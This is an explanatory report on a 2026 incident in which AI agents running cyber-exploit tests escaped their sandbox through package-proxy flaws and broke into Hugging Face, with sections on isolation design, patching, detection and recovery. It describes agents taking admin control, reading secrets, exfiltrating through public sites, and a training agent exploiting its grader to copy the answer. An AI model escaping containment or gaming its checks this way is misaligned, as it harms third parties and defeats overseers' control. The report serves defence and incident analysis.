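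| Read-only snapshot | The installer reads it from a fixed set of files | Repeatable experiments, including those in which agents choose their own packages |
| Image built in advance, with no network | It is already installed | Tests with known requirements |

A filtered live proxy is the most convenient option because researchers can install almost any package, including one released that morning. But a single flaw in the proxy's address checks can open a route out of the isolated network, as happened with OpenAI's Artifactory.

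With an allowlisted mirror, a separate downloader fetches approved packages on a schedule and copies them to the mirror, which has no internet connection. A request for anything else fails. The agents who took over Artifactory in June could perhaps have taken over a mirror running the same software, but that would not have given them an internet connection. They also could not have made the downloader fetch their hostile Ruby package in July, because jobs don't decide what it fetches. The drawback is that a researcher who needs an unusual package has to wait for someone to approve it.

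This protection depends on keeping the downloader and the mirror separate. If one program both answers requests from jobs and contacts registries, it is still a live proxy, even if it only allows approved package names. The downloader should also start every transfer, so that an attacker who controls the mirror cannot connect to the downloader.

A read-only snapshot is a set of package files copied on a particular date and stored on a disk that jobs can read but not change. Many installers can read packages from an ordinary folder, so the sandbox may not need a package server. Removing the server also removes the tokens, administrator accounts and parsing code that agents attacked in Artifactory, along with the ability to store files there. With a snapshot, two runs a month apart install identical packages. Security fixes don't arrive until the next snapshot, but this is less serious in a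 sandbox that holds no secrets and has no connection to the outside.

The strictest option is to install everything in an image beforehand and run the job with no network access. The machine that builds the image still has to install packages from outside, so it needs its own isolation. This design can't be used when an agent must browse the web or find its own tools.

A cyber test like those in ExploitGym needs a target to attack and a private connection to it, but it shouldn't need the internet. However, a model that can't download a tool it wants may score lower, and OpenAI was trying to measure the most its models could do. Including a wide range of tools in the image or a snapshot would reduce this problem. OpenAI's network rules already varied by workload before July, yet its cyber tests, which had some safeguards switched off, ran with access to a live proxy. As the riskiest jobs,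 they should have had one of the stricter designs.

Even a sandbox with no network access has to receive commands and return results, and an attacker can abuse that connection. During one OpenAI training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, and then copied the original into its answer. The systems that send inputs to a sandbox and grade its results are therefore possible attack paths as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists software that processes model outputs among the workloads that now need stronger isolation.

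### Why layers must be independent

Suppose two barriers stand between a sandbox and the internet, and each has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred. If every failure comes from a component that both barriers share, the chance is still one in ten, and the second barrier adds no protection.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. Let *c* be the chance that the shared component fails, and *q* the chance that a barrier fails independently of it. Each barrier's overall chance of failure stays at one in ten if 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*) = 0.1. The chance that both barriers fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*².

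| Chance that the shared component fails | Chance that both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

If two barriers share a component with a 5% chance of failing, they are more than five times as likely to fail together as two independent barriers. Adding a third barrier that relies on the same component lowers the risk only from 5.3% to 5.0%, while adding one that shares nothing with the others lowers it to about 0.5%. Operators should therefore check what their existing barriers share before adding another.

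The shared component might be a password, an administrator's account, a cloud account or a piece of software. If two package proxies in a row run the same version of Artifactory, one zero-day can defeat both. A firewall inside a virtual machine and another outside it are more independent, because taking over the virtual machine does not give an attacker control of the outer firewall. That separation is probably why OpenAI's outbound controls still worked on 9 July against an agent that controlled its own virtual machine.

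Adding a barrier reduces the risk of escape only if an attacker has to pass it in addition to the others. An agent that failed to get through OpenAI's firewall could try Artifactory instead, and each additional route out increases the risk. If a sandbox can contact three services and each independently has a one in ten chance of providing a way out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

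These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure very accurately the chance that a barrier contains an unknown flaw. They also need to account for repeated attempts. If each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks carried a 1% chance of escape, a single run of the test would produce about nine escapes.

### OpenAI's new network design

On 20 July OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from workloads in its research container service. It deleted the private links between that service and WebCache, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. It also cut off access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the research containers.

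The longer-term design sorts workloads by risk. OpenAI forbids direct or transitive internet access for high-risk or untrusted workloads. They may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can use the same service, and OpenAI may let them fetch live pages through it case by case.

The cached service could weaken network isolation in the same way as Artifactory. If it returns only pages that OpenAI stored beforehand, it works much like a snapshot. But if the servers that high-risk workloads use can also fetch live pages for other workloads, an agent that took over one of those servers could use its internet connection. Separate servers for the two uses would remove this path. OpenAI does not say whether it has separated them, or how its research containers now obtain packages.

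OpenAI now restricts high-risk workloads with two independent sets of network controls, one for the sandbox and one for the wider cluster. An agent that defeats the sandbox controls should still have to get past the cluster controls.

Cluster controls alone might not be enough, because agents became administrators of an OpenAI cluster on 19 July. OpenAI has therefore added network gateways, separate firewalls, and controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes. For this to work, an operator has to keep the credentials for changing a gateway out of the cluster it contains, and deny the cluster's administrators permission to create a route around it. OpenAI says it wants even an attacker who controls a whole cluster to find "minimal, if any, paths outward".

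OpenAI said on 21 July that its stricter controls were slowing research. In late August, some workloads were returning under the new rules while others still needed upgrades. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, who thinks the measures are probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI implements them well. He questions whether OpenAI can keep up as its models improve. His assessment seems fair, although outsiders cannot yet check the implementation.

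### Whether this was an ordinary security failure

Security specialists disagree with OpenAI about how much the design of its sandbox was to blame. Horatau, a security engineer, calls the agents' shared access to Artifactory a classic failure of segregation, which means keeping systems apart so that a compromise of one does not spread. Horatau points out that the makers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break in, so they try to limit the damage. Horatau thinks OpenAI did not assume this.

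Сизов (2026), in *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*, relays a TechCrunch report in which Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, called the incident a containment failure. The article argues that security professionals expect software flaws, so the real mistake was putting a package service in the sandbox. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also sees mainly a systems problem, but contrasts it with a problem in the models' alignment, which is a separate question.

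OpenAI puts more weight on its models' capabilities. It says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that agents got out by chaining unknown flaws. It also says the earlier controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It calls the incident a "critical shift" because automated agents can now find and combine such flaws without human direction.

The two explanations are largely compatible. Artifactory's position in the network meant that one flaw could be enough for an escape, and the models' ability made them likely to find one. OpenAI's remedies support Horatau on the first point. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers and rebuilt the network so that one compromised service should no longer provide a way out. If unknown flaws had been the whole problem, it could have kept Artifactory and waited for JFrog's patches.

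Horatau's account is less complete on the second point. OpenAI had a second barrier in its outbound controls, which held on 9 July. Poor segregation at OpenAI also doesn't explain how agents found new flaws in Hugging Face's production systems. Horatau writes that most mid-size organisations would recognise the same failings in their own networks. If so, a common design is no longer safe against attackers that can find zero-days quickly, which is close to what OpenAI says. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, makes a similar distinction. It expresses little surprise that vulnerabilities could be chained, but far more at how good agents already are at finding such chains.

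SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the incident a failure of testing and containment, which engineers and managers can fix. But he also thinks advanced AI is changing what attackers can do.

Horatau also argues that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability came from both the model and its environment. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this. The model behind most of the intrusion had trained while the route through Artifactory was open, and its attempts to probe its surroundings became more common during part of that training. OpenAI says that training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Weak isolation during training may therefore have helped make the model more inclined to look for gaps in isolation.

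The main disagreement is over what OpenAI should have foreseen. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported on 16 November that the state was suing the company over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. The state agrees with OpenAI that the models can find new vulnerabilities, but argues that the company should therefore have expected an escape. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

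OpenAI's case is stronger for May than for July. When agents first got through Artifactory, the flaw was new and package proxies were a normal part of closed networks. Even then, OpenAI had reason to expect that models it built to find vulnerabilities would find some in the software around them. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, yet after the June takeover of the proxy, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests with a rebuilt proxy that was still connected to the internet. The flaw that agents used next was unknown, but OpenAI could have foreseen another escape by the same route.

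## How unknown flaws are found, reported and patched

On 6 July 2026 OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, and by 8 July agents were reaching the internet through a different Artifactory flaw. Network isolation can limit what an attacker gains from such flaws, but removing them requires a patch from the maker, which the operator of a self-hosted server must install.

### The stages of a flaw's life

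A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. Five events then largely decide how much harm it does:

1. Someone discovers that the code is exploitable.
2. An attacker uses the flaw for the first time.
3. Someone reports it to the software's maker.
4. The maker releases a patch.
5. The operator of a particular machine installs the patch.

The order varies. If a researcher discovers the flaw and reports it privately, the first attack may come after the patch, or never.

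The window of exposure is the time during which an attacker could exploit a flaw on a particular machine. It opens when an attacker learns of the flaw and closes when the machine's operator installs the patch or blocks the attack in some other way. Nobody works on a fix until a defender notices the flaw. Once someone reports it to the software's maker, the remaining exposure depends on how quickly the maker releases a patch and how quickly the operator installs it.

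People who find a flaw usually keep it secret until the maker has a patch, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This protects customers as long as no attacker knows about the flaw. If attackers already do, customers remain exposed and don't know to take precautions.

### From first use to public notice in Artifactory

Agents first used the token-renewal flaw, CVE-2026-65616, on 26 June. OpenAI's responders found the takeover on 5 July and reported the flaw the next day, 10 days after its first use. JFrog published it 21 days after the report, on 27 July.

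OpenAI ended its own exposure on 6 July by blocking the vulnerable routes. Other companies running Artifactory did not know about the flaw, so they had no reason to do the same. Some may already have had the fix, because JFrog gives the fixed version as 7.146.27, an earlier build than 7.146.34, which fixed most of the other July flaws on that branch. Customers who install every build promptly can therefore receive a fix before JFrog announces it, but an attacker who compares the old and new builds may work out what the flaw was.

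| Flaw | First known use | JFrog's public notice | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token renewal (CVE-2026-65616) | 26 June | 27 July | 31 |
| Container-image cache (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | 12 August | 34 |
| Ruby packages (probably CVE-2026-65617) | 13 July | 27 July | 14 |

JFrog says OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities immediately. That is a fair description of how OpenAI handled the token flaw once responders had found it. It is less clear whether OpenAI immediately disclosed the SSRF flaw that first let agents out on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access around that time, but OpenAI does not say when it reported the flaw.

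JFrog then fixed many more flaws in Artifactory. It published 13 on 27 July, 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August. That makes 43 in just over a month, compared with 20 in its list for the previous four and a half years. The increase probably came from more people looking for flaws with better tools, since the code is unlikely to have become so much worse in one summer.

### Whether OpenAI was fully patched within two days

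JFrog argues that remediation speed is now "the leading security factor", citing the fact that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog does not identify that event. The outage that began late on 4 July fits best, because OpenAI brought the rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also groups the outage, the patch and the report to JFrog together.

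The same repair took more than nine days counting from the first use of the token flaw, and 40 days counting from the first successful SSRF attack. JFrog's figure measures how quickly OpenAI acted once it understood that it had a problem, but leaves out most of the time between the first successful attack and the repair.

A "fully patched" server can still have unknown flaws. OpenAI's measures stopped the June attack, but less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent reached the internet through another zero-day. By 13 July, agents had also exploited the container-image cache and the processing of Ruby packages. No patch existed for any of these three flaws, so installing patches faster would not have helped.

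JFrog's argument is stronger for flaws that are already public. On 28 August it disclosed and patched CVE-2026-82329, which could give administrator rights to someone with no account. According to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329*, the security company watchTowr had seen attackers creating administrator tokens on vulnerable servers by 1 September. An operator who upgraded within a day or two would probably have been safe, but a monthly update could have come too late.

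Fast patching matters most after a flaw is disclosed. A proxy without an internet connection would have protected OpenAI from the July zero-days better than any patching schedule. JFrog partly accepts this, since it also says that agents make extra layers of defence necessary. It has a commercial reason to emphasise speed, because it sells a cloud version of Artifactory that it patches itself.

### What patching can do when flaws come in series

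In a simple model, attackers find a new usable flaw in a product every *D* days on average, at random times, and each flaw stays open for *W* days. The chance that at least one flaw is open on a given day is then 1 − *e*^(−*W*/*D*), where *e* is about 2.718. Faster patching shortens *W* and so lowers this chance. The table uses invented values.

| Days each flaw stays open | New flaw every 30 days | New flaw every 3 days |
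|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 28% | 96% |
| 2 | 6% | 49% |

The level of risk depends only on the ratio of *W* to *D*. If AI tools let attackers find flaws ten times as fast, defenders have to close each one ten times as fast to keep the risk the same. The right-hand column is close to the pace at OpenAI between 8 and 13 July. At that pace, OpenAI would have been exposed about half the time even if it had closed each flaw within two days. Two days is optimistic for a zero-day, because the count starts before any defender has noticed the flaw.

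Patching can also make *D* longer, because each repair removes a flaw and attackers have to search harder for the next. A maker gains more by checking the rest of its code for the same mistake or by switching off a risky feature. JFrog's July release fixed SSRF flaws in three package formats at once, but its checks had missed some, and in late August it had to fix SSRF flaws in two other parts of Artifactory. In September it disabled remote plugin deployment by default.

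New code can make *D* shorter again. CVE-2026-69105, which could let outsiders get untrusted packages into the cache, affected Artifactory's 7.161 branch but not the older 7.146 branch. A customer who upgraded from 7.146 to 7.161.15 for the July security fixes would have picked up this flaw, which JFrog published 16 days later. Installing the patched build of the older branch would have avoided it. It often makes sense to delay new features on a server at a security boundary while installing security fixes immediately.

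### Why self-hosted copies lag behind

JFrog can patch its cloud service for every customer at once, but self-hosted customers have to upgrade their own servers. JFrog says monitoring and updating take more effort and coordination in self-hosted setups.

Upgrades are also delayed because they contain more than security fixes. According to JFrog's release notes, Artifactory version 7.161.15 fixed nine numbered vulnerabilities, but it also moved to a new version of Java, added two services and ended support for an older method of indexing Cargo packages. Some existing Kubernetes settings would make the upgrade fail. Every build depends on the server, so operators have good reason to test these changes before upgrading.

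Most of the 12 August fixes, unlike most of the July fixes, came only in the 7.146 and 7.161 branches, so customers on older branches needed a larger upgrade.

Operators may also learn late that they need to act. Many rely on scanners to find machines with known flaws, and a scanner can't detect a flaw until its maker writes a check for it. Tenable's *JFrog Artifactory 7.161.x < 7.161.19 複数の脆弱性* (2026), the change history of one such check, begins on 2 September, eight days after JFrog released the fixes. Operators can find out sooner by reading the software maker's own notices.

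Official warnings can take longer still. CISA added CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports. JFrog had published the first flaw 46 days earlier and the second 30 days earlier. Attackers may have been exploiting them on unpatched servers, or CISA may have received evidence of older attacks.

JFrog has since limited what it makes public. Since 15 September, self-hosted customers have had to log in to get new releases and their full notes. On 26 October JFrog fixed several high-severity flaws but withheld the details, including any CVE numbers, to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. These limits make it harder for attackers to find the flaws by studying the patch, although an attacker with a customer's login can still compare the builds. Without the details, operators can't judge how urgent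 the update is or whether a workaround would be enough. Withholding details is reasonable for a few weeks if customers treat every such release as urgent.

An operator who keeps a test copy of the server can try an upgrade in hours instead of weeks. When that is still too slow, a temporary measure may protect the server until it is upgraded. For CVE-2026-82329, JFrog published a settings change for customers who could not upgrade quickly.

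### What ExploitGym measures

The test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July measures how well AI can turn a known flaw into an attack. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built it from 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and 193 from the Linux kernel. Each task gives an agent the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use these to develop an exploit that runs unauthorized code.

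The agent proves success by retrieving a secret value, called a flag, that it cannot reach by legitimate means. A second AI agent then checks whether the attempt used the intended flaw. One reviewing agent agreed with human experts on all 58 attempts that the experts had also judged, and another disagreed with them on two.

Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task, with standard defences and the companies' safety filters switched off. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The defences include randomising where a program's data is stored in memory, so that an attacker cannot easily predict its location.

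| Model | Flags captured | Success with the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The defences stopped more than 70% of the best model's exploits, so they are still worth having. But the model could do more than the results under the two-hour limit show. In a test with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after two hours and its progress never clearly levelled off, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped solving new ones after 30 minutes.

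Exploits were also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, including failures, or about $260 per successful exploit. A human specialist could easily spend days on a single exploit.

Scores have risen quickly since May, when the best result was 17.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports that the model solved 42.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI may have allowed more time or computing power.

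A perfect score may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks over many attempts, and some of those flaws may not be exploitable. If none of them are exploitable, Astra solved about 54% of the rest. OpenAI also believes these tasks were a significant reason its agents began probing their sandboxes.

### AI tools and the search for new flaws

ExploitGym's results offer some evidence about the discovery of flaws, although it was not designed to measure this. In 90 tasks, GPT-5.5 captured the flag through a flaw other than the one it had been given. Usually an agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases it decided the original was unusable and searched for another by reading the source code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Some of these flaws were probably already public, since the tasks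 use old versions of software.

Tests on current software avoid that problem. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had given it, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the maintainers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but solved none in the most difficult category.

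Researchers have used AI to find flaws in Artifactory as well. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68756* (2026) credits the discovery of a deserialization flaw to Ben Morris "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". An attacker must already be able to change stored session data to exploit it, so the flaw is less dramatic than those OpenAI's agents found. The record does not describe how Morris and Claude divided the work.

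It is less clear from the credits how other flaws were found. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026) and *CVE-2026-66381* (2026) each credit an OpenAI employee, who may have used models, studied what the agents had done in July or found the flaw by hand.

JFrog says the full chain of events behind the Hugging Face attack took 3 million GPU hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, which few criminal groups could spend on one attack. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of finding a zero-day, however, because JFrog does not explain what it includes, and the agents were working on test questions, not being directed to attack a particular company. An attacker with a clear target could probably spend far less.

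### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

JFrog is optimistic about AI tools because defenders can use them to find flaws before attackers do. Defenders have advantages over attackers. A software maker can search its own source code before releasing it, and one patch can protect every customer who installs it. An attacker who finds the same flaw may lose the use of it at any time.

The summer's fixes partly support this view. JFrog reserved a CVE number for the flaw that Morris and Claude found on 31 July and published the fix 12 days later. The same steps took nine days for CVE-2026-69105. JFrog took 95 days to publish CVE-2026-42016 after reserving its number in April. These dates do not show when JFrog first received a report or finished a patch, but they suggest that it can handle a large batch of flaws quickly.

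Operators can use the same tools on their own systems. Since the attack, OpenAI has used its models to search important parts of its infrastructure for vulnerabilities. It is also working towards continuous tests in which agents try to break its security rules, so that it finds new gaps before attackers do. Much of that work is still at an early stage.

Attackers need only one flaw on one machine that nobody has updated, and their tools seem to have improved most at exploiting flaws. In a June 2026 review, the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. When exploits for published flaws are easy to produce, operators have less time to install a patch. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit for a 15-day-old kernel flaw. The attacks on CVE-2026-82329 began within four days of the patch, although nothing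 indicates that those attackers used AI.

AI companies can delay attackers by controlling who uses their strongest models. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in Wang and colleagues' test, and the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools. Approved researchers can work without the filters, which gives defenders a head start until attackers get around the filters or obtain a comparable model without them.

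AI tools for finding flaws probably help makers of cloud services more than their attackers, because the makers can fix a flaw and protect all their customers within days. For self-hosted software, the same discoveries lead to more patches than many operators can install promptly, and attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes. Until those operators can upgrade within days, the tools will probably help their attackers more.

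## Detecting an intrusion and cleaning up after it

When attackers use a flaw that nobody has patched, the operator's next chance to stop them is to notice what they do afterwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face both received alerts while agents were still active, but lost time because nobody treated the alerts as urgent.

### Signals of a compromised worker

A worker converting a huge dataset uses a lot of processor time, memory and network capacity, so heavy use is weak evidence that an attacker controls it. Actions that no conversion job needs are better evidence.

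| Signal | Why a healthy system rarely produces it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A worker opens the special file that exposes its own environment | It already received those settings when it started | A debugging tool |
| A worker contacts the instance metadata service | Reading a table needs no cloud credentials | A cloud library looking for credentials |
| A worker starts a command shell or a download program | Format libraries do the reading | A maintenance script |
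| A worker connects to a new outside address | It normally uses the hub and a few storage services | A dataset that links to outside files |
| A worker lists Secrets, requests tokens or asks the cluster what its account may do | Conversion does not involve the cluster | A new version of the worker |
| A new administrator account appears on a shared service | Staff seldom create one | An emergency repair |

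The first signal would have been the most useful at Hugging Face, because the HDF5 file disclosure ran no commands. According to OpenAI's timeline, the worker returned its environment at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07. An alert on that file read could have warned Hugging Face more than 11 hours before the first command.

An even earlier sign, according to the security company Elastic, was that the agents first tried to make a worker fetch the cloud metadata address, and the platform's address allowlist blocked the request. Processing an ordinary dataset doesn't require a cloud machine's credentials, so even one such blocked request deserves a person's attention, though staff can easily ignore it because the defence worked.

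Outbound traffic is harder to judge. The agents sent commands and results through paste sites, other public services and datasets on Hugging Face. noze points out that these sites have excellent reputations, so a list of known bad addresses would not have helped. An alert the first time a worker contacts a site would catch some of this traffic. For traffic to Hugging Face, the operator can check whether the worker is writing to a dataset unrelated to its current job.

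Elastic recommends combining the worker's records with audit logs from the cluster and the cloud provider, because attackers often steal a credential in one place and use it in another. Elastic sells products that do this, and it tested one on synthetic data modelled on the attack. Its list of rules is therefore a starting point and doesn't prove that the rules would have stopped the agents.

Automated attackers also behave in distinctive ways. Hugging Face's responders saw agents repeat commands that had already succeeded, follow a skilled step with a malformed one, and search for the names of test tasks. Elastic suggests using such behavior to help interpret other alerts, not to block activity. These signs may become more useful because criminals now use agents too. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which agents used standard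 tools but left distinctive traces.

Operators can also plant a false credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems, though it does not say what kind.

### Why a research sandbox is harder to watch

A dataset worker repeats a few tasks, whereas a research sandbox is meant to run code that nobody has seen before. In a cybersecurity test, an agent is supposed to scan for services, start shells and attack a target.

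An alert that goes off whenever a job starts a shell can work well on preview workers and be useless in a sandbox. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform runs 10,000 preview jobs and 10,000 sandbox jobs a day, and attackers control one of each. If one healthy preview job in 5,000 starts a shell, staff get about two false alarms and one real one. If nine in ten sandbox jobs do, staff get about 9,000 alerts and have almost no chance of picking out the real one.

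Monitoring the services around the sandbox makes more sense. Package proxies and dataset workers have a narrow range of normal behaviour. A package proxy should not gain administrators or plugins unless staff request them, or send requests to itself on a user's behalf. Artifactory did all of these things at OpenAI in June.

### OpenAI's three alerts

On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

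Agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before, but the first confirmed use of a plugin to run commands there was on 29 June. If the responders had stopped the run and checked the server's accounts, they could probably have ended the takeover before then.

OpenAI found the takeover on 5 July partly because the agents had overloaded the server. The server became unavailable late on 4 July, and staff restoring it found an unauthorised account, repositories and plugins. An attacker that put less load on the server might have gone undetected for longer. The responders took the server offline and preserved its storage, but OpenAI says the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

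The third alert, for unusual identity requests involving Artifactory's roles, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, gained root on a node and created another Artifactory administrator.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule for serious alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule for the 19 July alert would have required a pause by about 12:33, before agents read the secrets. Responders would still have needed to know what to pause, and they did not connect the alert to ExploitGym until later. OpenAI is building tools to stop whole categories of tests at once.

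The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The responders knew the port sweep was real and what had caused it, but they misjudged its severity. OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours must be escalated, including attempts to get around a boundary, addresses that mistake more directly.

### Hugging Face's alert and the link between the two cases

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals and look for connections between them. The company says this system flagged the intrusion, but according to Hatagale, it did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. noze says the signals were never connected during the attack. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that correlating the signals revealed the compromise.

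The agents entered on a Saturday and Hugging Face cut their access on the Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend coverage was part of the problem.

Hugging Face still removed the intruders in about two and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to find the June takeover of Artifactory, and six days passed between the theft of the signing key on 13 July and the alert that led to the theft's discovery. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face's workers were never supposed to attack anything, so their behaviour had fewer innocent explanations.

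OpenAI did not at first know that the two cases were connected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

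### Language models in the investigation

Hugging Face's investigators recovered many of the agents' own logs from the outside application the agents had used as a launching point. The logs were too long to study by hand, and most of the actions in them had failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as explaining that these failures made it hard to pick out the steps that had worked.

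The investigators first tried hosted models, which run on a supplier's servers behind the supplier's safety filters. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. To analyse an attack, investigators have to submit real attack commands and ask what they do. An attacker trying to repair or improve the same commands could send almost the same request, and the supplier often cannot reliably tell who is asking.

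Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The investigators therefore did not depend on a supplier's filters, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face's systems. GLM-5.2 used a key the agents had left in their own logs to work out how they had scrambled their data, and it helped Hugging Face list the exposed credentials. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

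A language model can misread a command or invent a step. Hugging Face reduced this risk by checking the reconstructed actions against its platform's own logs. An operator should still replace every credential the attackers could have read, rather than rely on such a reconstruction to decide which ones are safe.

The Record reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a "trusted access program", which lets it use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. This helps companies that already have approval, but other victims might have to apply during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The advice is sound, but a large model needs expensive hardware, so smaller organisations may have to arrange to rent machines in advance.

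### The extent of the damage

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and its published packages and container images passed its checks.

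Elsewhere, OpenAI's models broke into four accounts on four outside services, Forlini reports. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Several of the published figures seem to conflict but measure different things:

| Figures | Why they differ |
|---|---|
| "More than 17,000" events, about 17,600 actions, or 17,613 | The first comes from Hugging Face's early disclosure, and the second is a rounded form of the third |
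| 17,600 actions or 6,280 clusters | These clusters are groups of related actions, not Kubernetes clusters |
| Four and a half days or two and a half | The longer period starts on 9 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face |
| Five datasets or a much wider intrusion | The five are customer content and leave out internal systems, code and credentials |
| No unauthorised code changes or a modified private repository | The agents' change stayed in a draft that nobody merged |

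Dubach reconciles the action counts, the durations and the dataset figure. The action counts include only what investigators recovered, so the true number could be higher.

OpenAI's report, published a month after Hugging Face's timeline, describes agents reading ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset and copying rows from a private dataset. OpenAI does not say whether these datasets are among the five that Hugging Face identified.

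### "No evidence found" and "did not happen"

Hugging Face's findings about what the agents left alone vary in strength. It compared the digests of its published packages and container images with the expected values. A match is direct evidence that a file has not changed, as long as the attackers could not also change the expected value.

The finding about public models and datasets is weaker. Their owners change them often, so the hub cannot check every file against one fixed list. The agents also held tokens with write access from 14 users, and a change made with one of these could look like the owner's work. Nothing suggests that they altered anyone's model this way, but the possibility is a good reason for users to follow Hugging Face's advice to replace their tokens and review recent account activity.

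The network logs show no bulk copying from the internal database, but that does not rule out small transfers. OpenAI reports that the agents' script uploaded limited database results from the workers.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI of how its models behaved between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover the events of 19 July or audit the damage at Hugging Face. Both companies hired outside security specialists, but the public figures for the damage come from the companies.

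### The order of recovery

An operator that finds an intruder should generally work in this order:

1. Cut the attacker's access. Isolate the affected machines from the network and revoke any credential that works from elsewhere, such as a cloud key or VPN key.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy disks, memory and logs to a place the attacker cannot reach.
3. Rebuild the machines from clean images, with the original flaw fixed or blocked.
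4. Issue new credentials and signing keys to the rebuilt machines.

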